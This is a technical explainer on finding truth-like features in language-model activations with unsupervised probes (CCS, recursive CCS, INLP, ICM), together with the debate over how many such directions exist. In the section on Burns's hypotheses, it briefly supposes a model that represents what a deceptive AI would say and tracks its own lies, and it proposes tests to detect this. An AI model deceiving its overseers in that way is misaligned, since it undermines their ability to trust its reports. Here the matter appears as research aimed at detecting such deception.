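# Finding many distinct features in neural network activations

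## Features, probes and the reason to look for several

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Those numbers often encode properties of the input that nobody explicitly taught the network to track, such as the mood of a text or whether a statement in it is true. To find such a property, researchers usually start with examples labeled with the right answers. Sometimes nobody has trustworthy answers, and researchers know only a rule that the property must obey, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They can then search the network's numbers for anything that obeys the rule. Several properties may obey it, so researchers may find the wrong one and have to keep searching until they have found them all.

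*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) gives "Are cats mammals?" as an example of a question with a clear answer. Answering it both ways produces "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These texts form a contrast pair, which is a pair of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the property sought, here truth.

A language model splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activations. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the list has 8,192 entries. The usual place to read activations is the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel where each layer adds its output to the running total from earlier layers. Burns and colleagues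 read the activations at the last token of each text, normally in the last layer. The pair about cats thus becomes two points in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list.

A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Projecting a point onto it means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which leaves a single number. If the network represents truth along some direction, the "Yes" point should land towards one end of it and the "No" point towards the other. A linear probe turns such a number into a probability:

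p(a) = σ(θ·a + b)

Here a is the activations, θ is a list of learned weights (a direction times a scale), b is a learned offset, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A good truth probe would give the "Yes" text about cats a probability near 1 and the "No" text a probability near 0.

In a labelled search, the researcher supplies the right answer for each text and adjusts θ and b until the probabilities match. An unlabelled search uses only the pairs and requires the two probabilities in each pair to add up to one. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, is an unlabelled search with an extra term that rules out giving every text 0.5. Its accuracy, averaged over five models and ten datasets, was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for labelled probes.

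Labels therefore helped considerably on questions that people can answer. The reason to avoid them is that, on questions people cannot answer, they would carry the labellers' errors into the probe. CCS does not determine which end of a direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues still used labels to score each probe under whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They also point out that the method requires a network that can judge the statement and actually does so while processing it.

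### What counts as a feature

From here on, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. The truth of the answer about cats is a feature if the activations carry it, but the direction along which they carry it is not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes this content sense of "feature" (the property) from the vehicle sense (the thing inside the network that carries it). Many authors use the word for the vehicle, but they disagree about which vehicle it refers to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the candidates, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

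It is also hard to say which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without committing to any. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat" or "car", although it looks like a mixture of the two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any property the network uses that people have not discovered, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

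Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define a feature as something that both predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it, so that changing the feature changes what the network does. A probe's accuracy measures only prediction. It shows that the information is in the activations, but the network may not use it. A linear probe also assumes that the feature lies along a direction, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

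### Why one search may not be enough

Truth gives opposite values to the two texts about cats, and so does "what a human would say", because people agree that cats are mammals. Both properties obey the rule and have identical values on this pair, so the pair can't be used to distinguish them. A truth-like feature is one that satisfies the consistency constraints expected of truth, whether or not it tracks what is true. An unlabelled search that stops at the first such feature doesn't show which one it has found.

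A network can represent more than one point of view on the same statement. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses short stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is not looking. For an all-knowing observer, "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true and "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false, while for Noor the values are reversed. Each point of view gives the two statements opposite values, as the rule requires, and in the version where Noor sees the swap, they agree.

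Zhu and colleagues trained labelled linear probes on the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's view accurately. On the character's view, most did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers passed 80% accuracy. The model also appears to use this information. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "true for the character, false for the observer", the model's accuracy on questions about a character's false belief rose from 33% to 66%, while a random push left it at 33%. The targeted push also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories where the character's belief was correct.

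Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found something similar for the opinions of past eras. They compared false statements that people of a given period would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin's time, with false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe trained on labelled examples told the two kinds apart with 95.2% accuracy. The cosine similarity between its direction and that of their truth probe was −0.003, about what two random directions would give (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This is weaker evidence for a second truth-like feature than the milk story, since the probe was trained only to separate false statements from one another and may not satisfy the negation rule. The result still suggests that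 "what people then would have endorsed" is not just a weaker version of the truth feature.

Both studies used labels, so they do not show which point of view an unlabelled search would return. Barez and colleagues warn more generally against stopping early. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but refusal could also be represented elsewhere in the network.

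### Burns's four hypotheses

In 2022 Collin Burns, first author of the CCS work, proposed how a search might overcome this difficulty. He considered a future language model that is still trained to predict human text but has learned facts no person knows. Representing what a human would say would help such a model predict text, so CCS might find that representation instead of the model's own belief. (He used "belief" loosely to mean what the model internally treats as true, without making a philosophical claim.) He guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and had no separate belief of their own. His plan for the future model rested on four hypotheses.

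1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. On an arbitrary question it may be useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so. Burns saw little use in a standing representation of whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asked for it.
2. Researchers can find and list all of these features, using something like CCS.
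3. One of the features on the list is whether the input is actually true, as far as the model can tell. Burns argued that after a run of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, a good predictor of text should expect another correct answer, and so has a reason to keep track of truth. He put his confidence that such a representation would exist at about 75–80%, most of it resting on the allowance that developers could change the prompt or the training to bring it about.
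4. Researchers can pick that feature out of the list without labels.

For the listing step, Burns suggested in passing that one could find one truth-like feature, then find another that achieves low loss and is decorrelated with the first, and so on. Low loss means that the new probe satisfies the consistency constraint well. Decorrelated means that its outputs have zero correlation with those of the earlier probe over the dataset, which stops the search from returning the same feature again. However, this requirement is a problem for the features Burns wanted to separate. People are right about most everyday questions, so "true" and "what a human would say" are correlated on an ordinary dataset. If the first probe reads one of these features accurately, a probe that is uncorrelated with it cannot be a fully accurate reading of the other.

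Burns measured in bits the information still needed to choose among the features once they were listed. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list, so choosing among N candidates takes log₂ N bits. He imagined needing 1 to 3 bits, which corresponds to a list of two to eight features. He thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference, and that getting to such a list might be almost the whole problem.

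The small number of bits somewhat understates the difficulty, because human labels can't be relied on to supply them. Labels can separate two candidates only on questions where the candidates disagree, and where the model's belief differs from human opinion, the labels will match human opinion. The choice therefore has to be made without them. Burns's main idea was to use questions too hard for any human. On these, the feature for "what a human would say" should stay near 50/50, while the model's belief should give a confident answer. This test fails if the model also represents what a deceptive AI would say, since that feature could be confident too. For this case, Burns sketched another test, which assumes that a deceptive speaker has to keep track of its own lies. If so, it should be easier to predict where the two candidates disagree from the representations behind the deceptive answers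 than from those behind the honest ones. No number of bits will help if the list of candidates doesn't include the model's belief.

This proposal came without an experiment, as the published tests of CCS searched for a single direction. Burns called the hypotheses tentative and expected some of them to be wrong in some way. Two papers from 2026 seem to weaken the hope that truth-like features are few. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth probes carry over poorly to harder tasks within the same domain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, found truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B that range from very general to domain-specific, including five general ones at right angles to each other. These five directions may not correspond to five features, however, because several directions can encode the same property.

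### Two counting questions

Burns's first hypothesis is about how many features satisfy a given constraint. For truth, the constraint is that a feature in the activations gives opposite values to the two halves of every pair in the dataset. The number depends on the dataset, on how strictly a probe must satisfy the constraint, and on when two probes count as different. Suppose a truth probe gives the halves of a pair 0.9 and 0.1, and a probe for human opinion gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Their average gives 0.8 and 0.2, which also add up to one, and so do the values of any other weighted average. Counting every probe that satisfies the constraint would therefore produce an endless list of mixtures. A useful count needs a further test, for example that the probes classify a meaningful share of inputs differently.

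Burns's plan does not depend on how many features the network has in all. A layer could hold millions of features of which only three behave like truth. The number of dimensions does not obviously limit the total. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In one of their small artificial networks, five features shared two dimensions when each feature was absent from most inputs, an arrangement they call superposition.

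The total number of features may not be well defined. One common way to look for all of them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features found this way are not the only possible decomposition of a network's activity, so two researchers could study the same layer and arrive at different lists and totals without either making a mistake.

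## Stating a consistency constraint and finding the first feature

Researchers need a dependable way to find one truth-like feature before they can look for a second. CCS finds one in six steps. Burns and colleagues describe these steps for yes-no questions, but the steps work for any property with two mutually exclusive values, such as whether a film review is positive or negative.

1. Build the contrast pairs. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer. Some tasks have more than two possible answers, for example when a news article may belong to any of four topics. In those cases Burns and colleagues paired the right answer with a random wrong one.
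2. Read the activations. The network processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations for each at one layer and one token. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Centre each half. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train the probe. Starting from a random direction, an optimiser adjusts θ and b to lower the loss described below. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.
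5. Average the two outputs. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", so CCS takes their average, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).
6. Resolve the sign. The researcher still has to decide whether a high average means "Yes" or "No".

Without centring, a probe could satisfy the constraint perfectly by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes". It would give 1 to one text in every pair and 0 to the other, regardless of which is true. Centring removes this feature. The scores θ·a then average zero over the "Yes" texts and also over the "No" texts, so a linear probe cannot separate the two groups by their average score. Burns and colleagues centred the activations separately for each wording of the question. They also rescaled them, which mattered less.

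The consistency constraint doesn't determine the sign, because "false" satisfies it just as "true" does. Burns and colleagues say that the sign could in principle be determined without labels, provided the network can evaluate statements joined by "and". Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in different groups. One of them must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts that combined statement in is the false one.

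For most datasets, they sampled 1,000 questions, trained on 60% of them and used about nine wordings of each. CCS often worked with far fewer pairs, sometimes only one, though results from such small runs varied widely between datasets.

### The loss

For a single pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, they add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss for the pair is 0.05. CCS averages the loss over all pairs.

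| Outputs for the pair | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither term is enough by itself. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.5 has a consistency term of zero, and one that always outputs 0 has a confidence term of zero. With both terms, the loss for a constant output c is (2c − 1)² + c², which has a minimum of 0.20 at c = 0.4. A trained probe whose loss is not clearly below 0.20 therefore does little better than a constant output.

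A low CCS loss does not mean the outputs are reliable probabilities. Changing the outputs from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 keeps their sum at one and lowers the confidence term from 0.09 to 0.01, no matter how uncertain the network is about the question. The outputs therefore tend to be too confident, and they are more useful for sorting answers into two groups than for measuring uncertainty.

### What the confidence term does

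Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested whether the term does anything else. They trained probes on layer 16 of the language model Llama-2-7b, with 30 random starts for each of nine datasets. They removed parts of the loss on the five datasets where CCS already worked well. Three of these contain simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and two contain reviews. Their confidence term was a symmetric variant that is also small when an output is close to 1.

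With both terms, average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% across the five datasets. It was 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone, but between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term, which expresses the logical rule, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which was meant to prevent a technical failure.

One possible explanation was that, without the confidence term, the probes had collapsed to a constant output of 0.5. In Schouten and Bloem's set-up, which has no offset b, this happens when the score θ·a is zero for every text. Either θ is all zeros, or it is at right angles to all the training activations, which can easily happen when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of θ at one and removing every direction in which the training activations had no component. Accuracy with the consistency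 term alone stayed between 58% and 74%.

One problem remains, which is that probabilities close to 0.5 add up to almost one whatever the input. Suppose one probe gives the two halves of a pair scores of 0.04 and 0.02, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of 0.510 and 0.505. Its consistency term is about 0.0002. Another probe gives scores of 4 and −3, which become 0.982 and 0.047, and its consistency term is about 0.0009. The first probe is better on consistency alone, even though it puts both texts on the same side of 0.5. The confidence term reverses the ranking, because it is about 0.25 for the first probe and about 0.002 for the second.

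To lower the confidence term, a probe must produce large scores. If the length of θ is fixed, it can do this only by using a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem checked this by comparing the learned directions with the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in the data. On a set of film reviews, probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, while probes trained for consistency alone were nearly orthogonal to the first few.

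Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative, meaning that the two scores should cancel almost completely compared with their size. The confidence term achieves this only roughly. It steers the search away from directions with almost no variation, but it also favours high-variance directions when the feature sought is faint. A search for every truth-like feature is therefore likely to find a prominent feature first, which may not be the most consistent one.

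CCS tends towards directions of high variance, but it does not always choose the one with the most. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two centred halves of each pair and sorts the pairs by the direction in which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one point below that of CCS. But when Schouten and Bloem applied it at the full stop ending each statement about cities, its accuracy was only 51%, while the direction of second-greatest variation gave 97%. CCS scored 98% to 99% there.

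The ablation covers one layer of one model and leaves out the datasets where CCS performed poorly. It gives good evidence that the confidence term has a second role, but it doesn't show what each term contributes when CCS could find any of several features.

### Random starts and changes of wording

The optimiser in step 4 starts from a random direction, and on some datasets the result depends on where it starts. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer token, all 30 starts gave nearly the same accuracy on the five easier datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, individual probes scored from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, they scored from 51% to 68%.

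Keeping the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, helps only if that probe tracks the feature sought. This seems doubtful on COPA, where the most consistent direction Schouten and Bloem found seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The two answers to a COPA question often differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, so pleasantness can also satisfy the constraint. Farquhar and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that CCS can find features other than truth. More generally, Schouten and Bloem found that results depended on the probe's starting point when the dataset failed to isolate a single contrasting feature.

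Disagreement between starts may therefore be a sign that there is more than one feature to find, and the runs that CCS normally discards could have found some of them. But restarting is a haphazard way to collect features, because all thirty starts could find the same one. Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on the start by recasting the search as an eigenproblem, a matrix calculation that returns a set of directions at once.

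A probe should also keep working when a statement is phrased differently. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested this in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They used pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. In some pairs, the statements differ only by the word "not". In others, they are worded differently, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, giving four texts per pair, and trained a CCS probe on these texts.

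One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the probe's outputs for the two statements followed by "Yes", plus the product of its outputs for the two followed by "No". The index is close to 0 if the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. It is 0.5 if all four outputs are 0.5.

In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by only 0.073 on average between the dataset that used only "not" and the one that also included free rewording. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" gave an average difference of 0.322. The probes therefore seem to respond to the meaning of the negation and not just to the sentence's form.

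This stability finding covers only probes that worked reasonably well, because Sadiekh and colleagues left out cases with an accuracy below 62.5%. Probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. Even at that level of accuracy, the median contradiction index in the larger models was 0.41, closer to the 0.5 of an undecided probe than to zero. The researchers also averaged ten runs of CCS, so their results do not address the problem of random starts.

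### Constraints for other concepts

Truth obeys other rules besides negation, and other concepts have their own rules. *Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape* (Hänni et al., 2023) describes a general method for using such rules to find features. The researcher chooses one or more concepts, lists relations that their values must satisfy, and turns each relation into a term of a loss over candidate features.

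Many relations are equations between the values of a concept on a small group of inputs. To turn such an equation into a loss, the researcher moves everything to one side and squares it. Negation requires f(Q) + f(not Q) = 1, where f is the candidate feature and Q a statement. The squared difference between the two sides is the consistency term of CCS. With several relations, the loss becomes a weighted sum:

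L(f) = Σₚ λₚ Σₜ rₚ(f, t)²

Here p indexes the relations and t indexes the groups of inputs. The term rₚ(f, t) is the amount by which f breaks relation p on group t, and λₚ is the weight on that relation. The loss can also include requirements that are not equations. For example, to require that a feature be far from constant, the researcher can subtract its variance from the loss.

Before running the search, the researcher should consider what else could achieve a low loss and add relations that exclude it. Hänni gives the example of looking for how much a model values different outcomes. One might require that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but the expectation of any quantity, such as money, obeys this rule too. With too few relations, the search is unlikely to settle on the right feature. Too many can also make it fail, because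 some may describe how people think about a concept and not how the network represents it, in which case the search is for a feature the network doesn't have.

The examples that follow were proposals, because Hänni's team had not yet run the new experiments when the post appeared. Two of the examples come from *Possible Ways to Expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, an earlier post by four members of the team, including Hänni and Laurito.

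The confidence term pushes every output towards 0 or 1, which makes no sense for a statement such as "My next coin toss will land heads". Hänni and colleagues wanted to replace it with further rules of probability. For two statements P and Q, the probabilities of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "Q and not P" and "neither P nor Q" must add up to one. Giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would break this rule, because the four would add up to two. A stricter version also requires the probability of P to equal that of "P and Q" plus that of "P and not Q".

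These rules may still not be enough. A probe that gives 0.5 to every simple statement and 0.25 to every combination meets all of them, but it detects only whether the text combines two statements. For unrelated statements, this is a valid assignment of probabilities, so further rules of the same kind would not exclude it. The loss must also favor informative probes. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the CCS loss to any number of related claims, each in several phrasings, and also favors decisive probes. It suggests using the loss to judge whether a model has beliefs about these claims. If a probe can bring the incoherence close to zero, one might say that the model does. If not, the network may be relying on several conflicting rules of thumb.

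A commenter on the post by Hänni and colleagues suspected that the models of the time handled "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to read off the truth of combined statements with high accuracy. If a model cannot evaluate "P and Q", the extra constraint adds noise, and the test for the sign described above becomes less reliable too.

The second proposal adds a penalty whenever the probe gives different values to different wordings of the same question. This should exclude features that depend on phrasing, but it would not separate truth from "what a human would say", since human opinion does not normally change with the wording either. Schouten and Bloem report that Belrose and colleagues (2024) later added a term for agreement across paraphrases to a method closely related to CCS. Stoehr and colleagues (2024), cited by Sadiekh and colleagues, extended CCS beyond yes-no questions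 to ranking.

Hänni's post applies the recipe to a network that predicts how a physical system changes over time. Energy and electric charge stay constant as an isolated system evolves, but they differ between systems. A researcher can therefore search for features that stay constant over time but vary across unrelated states. Because physics has several conserved quantities, Hänni proposes looking for several uncorrelated features at once and comparing them with the known conserved quantities.

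This would be a useful test of any method for finding several features, because physicists know the right answers. The example also shows a weakness of using correlation to keep the features distinct. Suppose energy and charge, in suitable units, are uncorrelated over the dataset and have equal variance. Their sum and difference are then also conserved and uncorrelated, so the search could return these mixtures and satisfy every condition. Hänni raised the possibility of mixtures and asked whether the search would at least find the space that the familiar quantities span.

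### Searching over labels instead of directions

Researchers can also apply consistency to the answers themselves, without a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the labels that fit together best across a set of unlabelled examples. Unlike CCS, which adjusts a probe's weights until its outputs are consistent, ICM changes the labels and doesn't read the activations.

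The main criterion is mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can infer each label from all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes it out as a sum over the examples:

Σₙ log₂ P(label n | example n, all other examples with their labels)

A label contributes −1 if the model gives it a probability of one half and 0 if the model is certain of it, so a higher sum means a more predictable set of labels. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so ICM adds simple rules of logical consistency to block such shortcuts.

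CCS can use gradient descent to reduce its loss because a direction can change by tiny amounts. ICM searches over labels, which can only switch from one value to another, so it has to use discrete optimisation. It tries out changes to the labels without checking every possible set, since even 100 yes-no questions allow 2¹⁰⁰ sets of labels, or about 10³⁰.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* compares this criterion with a stricter one that measures the probability of the whole set of labels. Under the stricter criterion, the model predicts each label from the ones before it, while under ICM it predicts each label from all the others. The two approximately agree once there are so many examples that a few more hardly change the model's predictions. On a small set of questions, the labels that ICM scores highest may therefore differ from the set that is most probable under the model.

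Wen and colleagues used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. This is a far more realistic test than the question sets Burns and colleagues used to test CCS.

The result is less useful for finding features, because ICM returns a list of answers without locating anything in the network that represents them. It also doesn't determine which point of view the answers express, since answers that follow human opinion may be just as easy to predict from one another as true ones.

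## Repeating the search at right angles to earlier finds

Restarts of CCS can keep returning the same direction, so a search for several features needs a rule that keeps each run away from what earlier runs found. The simplest rule is to require every new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Nora Belrose suggested the idea, and Fabien Roger (2023) tested it in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* under the name recursive CCS, which runs ordinary CCS in a loop.

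1. Train a CCS probe on the centred activations.
2. Divide its weights θ by their length to get a direction d.
3. Remove the component along d from every activation, replacing a with a′ = a − (a·d)d.
4. Train a new CCS probe on the reduced activations and return to step 2.
5. Stop after a chosen number of rounds, or when the new probe's loss on held-out pairs is no longer clearly below 0.20, the loss of the best constant output.

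Step 3 is an ablation. For example, if a = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the projection a·d is 2, so the step subtracts 2d = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves a′ = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of a′ onto d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so later probes cannot use the component along d. Requiring the new θ to be orthogonal to d, without changing the activations, has the same effect because such a θ gives a and a′ the same score.

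Training on the reduced activations doesn't change θ along directions that have already been removed, so θ keeps any component its random starting value had along them. This component doesn't affect the scores, but the researcher has to subtract it before step 2, or the new direction will not be orthogonal to the old ones. Rounding errors also build up over many ablations. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, avoided this by keeping a list of all the directions and rebuilding the whole projection from it in every round.

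Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), developed by Ravfogel and colleagues, preceded recursive CCS and runs the same loop, but with a classifier trained on labels. The nullspace of a classifier is the set of activations to which it gives a score of zero. INLP stops when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to delete information, but the loop also produces a list of features. *Finding the Relevant Directions*, a page of documentation for the countergen software, points out that a user can take the first k directions from INLP, since it finds them one at a time.

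In their main test, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a single word. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network still reached 85%, so INLP had removed only what a linear classifier could use. Removing ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. For the language model BERT, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the part of the space that encodes gender.

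### Roger's experiment

Roger used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. Both are now several years old. Their activations have 1,024 and 4,096 entries, respectively. He read activations from the last layer of GPT-J and the last layer of the part of UnifiedQA that processes the input. He kept only the datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He repeated all his experiments with 10 random seeds and ran recursive CCS for 20 rounds.

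When he trained each probe on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Restarting ordinary CCS gave roughly the same direction each time on the datasets where CCS worked well, so restarts alone would probably have missed the later directions.

Roger then instead removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations of the true statements and those of the false ones. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and labelled probes, whereas removing a whole series of other directions had barely reduced it.

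The 20 rounds are less striking given that they removed only about 2% of the dimensions on UnifiedQA and about 0.5% on GPT-J. Even untrained probes score well above 50% on some of these datasets, so there seem to be many good directions.

Roger also scored the 20 directions by accuracy, which is different from consistency. In his separate test of ordinary CCS, the loss on held-out pairs was sometimes above 0.20. The probes often classified both answers to a question as true or both as false, but they still got most questions right because they tended to assign the right answer a higher probability of being true. A direction with high accuracy may therefore fail the consistency constraint on new data. Burns replied that he cared more about accuracy than loss, and that held-out loss mattered less for a method that trains without labels, since researchers can include the questions they care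 about in the training data.

### How both results can hold

Suppose the activations have just two entries, and both carry the same feature:

x = (s + e₁, s + e₂)

Here s is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with equal probability. The terms e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.01, so each is typically about 0.1 in size. A probe can read s from either entry almost without error. The two axes are at right angles, but their outputs are nearly the same. Each output has variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

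If the first search returns the first axis, ablating it leaves the second entry unchanged, so the next probe is as accurate as the first. The means of the true and false points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference of means lies along the diagonal between the axes. Removing that diagonal leaves only (e₁ − e₂)/√2, because s cancels out.

The first search would stop the second from succeeding only if it hit that diagonal almost exactly.

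| Direction removed | What the remaining direction carries | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First axis (45° from the diagonal) | s plus noise of 0.1 | nearly 100% |
| 10° from the diagonal | 0.25s plus noise of 0.1 | 99% |
| 1° from the diagonal | 0.02s plus noise of 0.1 | 60% |
| The diagonal itself | noise only | 50% |

CCS can succeed without finding the exact diagonal, since any direction near it also separates the two groups. With 20 entries instead of two, recursive CCS could return 20 orthogonal directions that all carry s.

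Word vectors had already shown the same pattern. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the gender experiment but removed only the difference between the male and female means. This single step reduced linear accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. The number of rounds therefore reflects how INLP works more than how many gender features the vectors contain.

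They attribute the difference to which points each method uses. The classifier in that experiment places its boundary in the widest gap between the two groups, so only the points near the gap determine its direction, whereas the difference of means uses every point. A direction can therefore separate two groups very well and still be poor for making them indistinguishable.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also tested what the extra INLP rounds were doing. After 35 rounds, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing the difference of means and then 34 random directions raised it almost as much, to an average of 0.478 over 500 runs. At least some of the later rounds therefore seem to have helped by reducing the number of dimensions rather than by removing subtler traces of gender.

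A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why the difference of means is so effective. If two groups have the same average activations, no linear probe can predict their labels with a lower expected loss than a constant output, under the losses normally used to train labelled probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a logistic probe fully trained on such data gives every input the same score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls to chance, however. A few extreme points can pull a group's average away from most of its members, and a linear classifier may then still separate most of the two groups after the ablation.

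### The dispute over what the directions mean

Roger took his result to mean that the models had many truth-like features, and that finding the one that matched a model's beliefs could be hard. If he was right, the few bits of information in Burns's plan would not be enough to identify it. He acknowledged that combinations of the 20 directions were often good candidates too, which suggests that the directions were not 20 separate features.

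Burns welcomed the experiment but disagreed with this reading. He wanted to know how many directions were functionally different, meaning that they sorted statements into true and false differently. His best guess was that the true and false statements formed two well-separated clusters. In a high-dimensional space, a great many planes can separate two such clusters, and each gives a different probe with the same classifications.

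Two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of them, so their accuracies don't show whether they found the same feature. At 1% they would be the same feature for Burns's purposes, but at 17% one of them might be tracking something else. Roger did not report how often the probes disagreed.

One reader proposed combining the 20 probes into an ensemble. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of just three probes with 91% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. Combining probes that make the same errors would not help. Roger expected little improvement, because a labelled probe can already learn any linear combination, and he left the test to others. Another reader thought that averaging would often help on held-out questions. A large gain would show that the probes have different noise, but they could still represent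 the same feature. In the two-number example, both entries measure s, and their average is a better estimate of s than either entry alone.

The dispute was also about the word "redundancy". Roger had argued that the data were not intrinsically redundant, since one direction contained all the linear information. Alex Mennen objected with a more general version of the example above, in which each of n entries carries the same quantity plus a little independent noise. Averaging the entries gives one direction with all the information, but n orthogonal directions each carry nearly all of it. Mennen argued that something like this must be happening whenever several orthogonal probes all recover a feature well. Roger agreed that the data were redundant in this sense, but said he had meant that a single ablation could remove the information.

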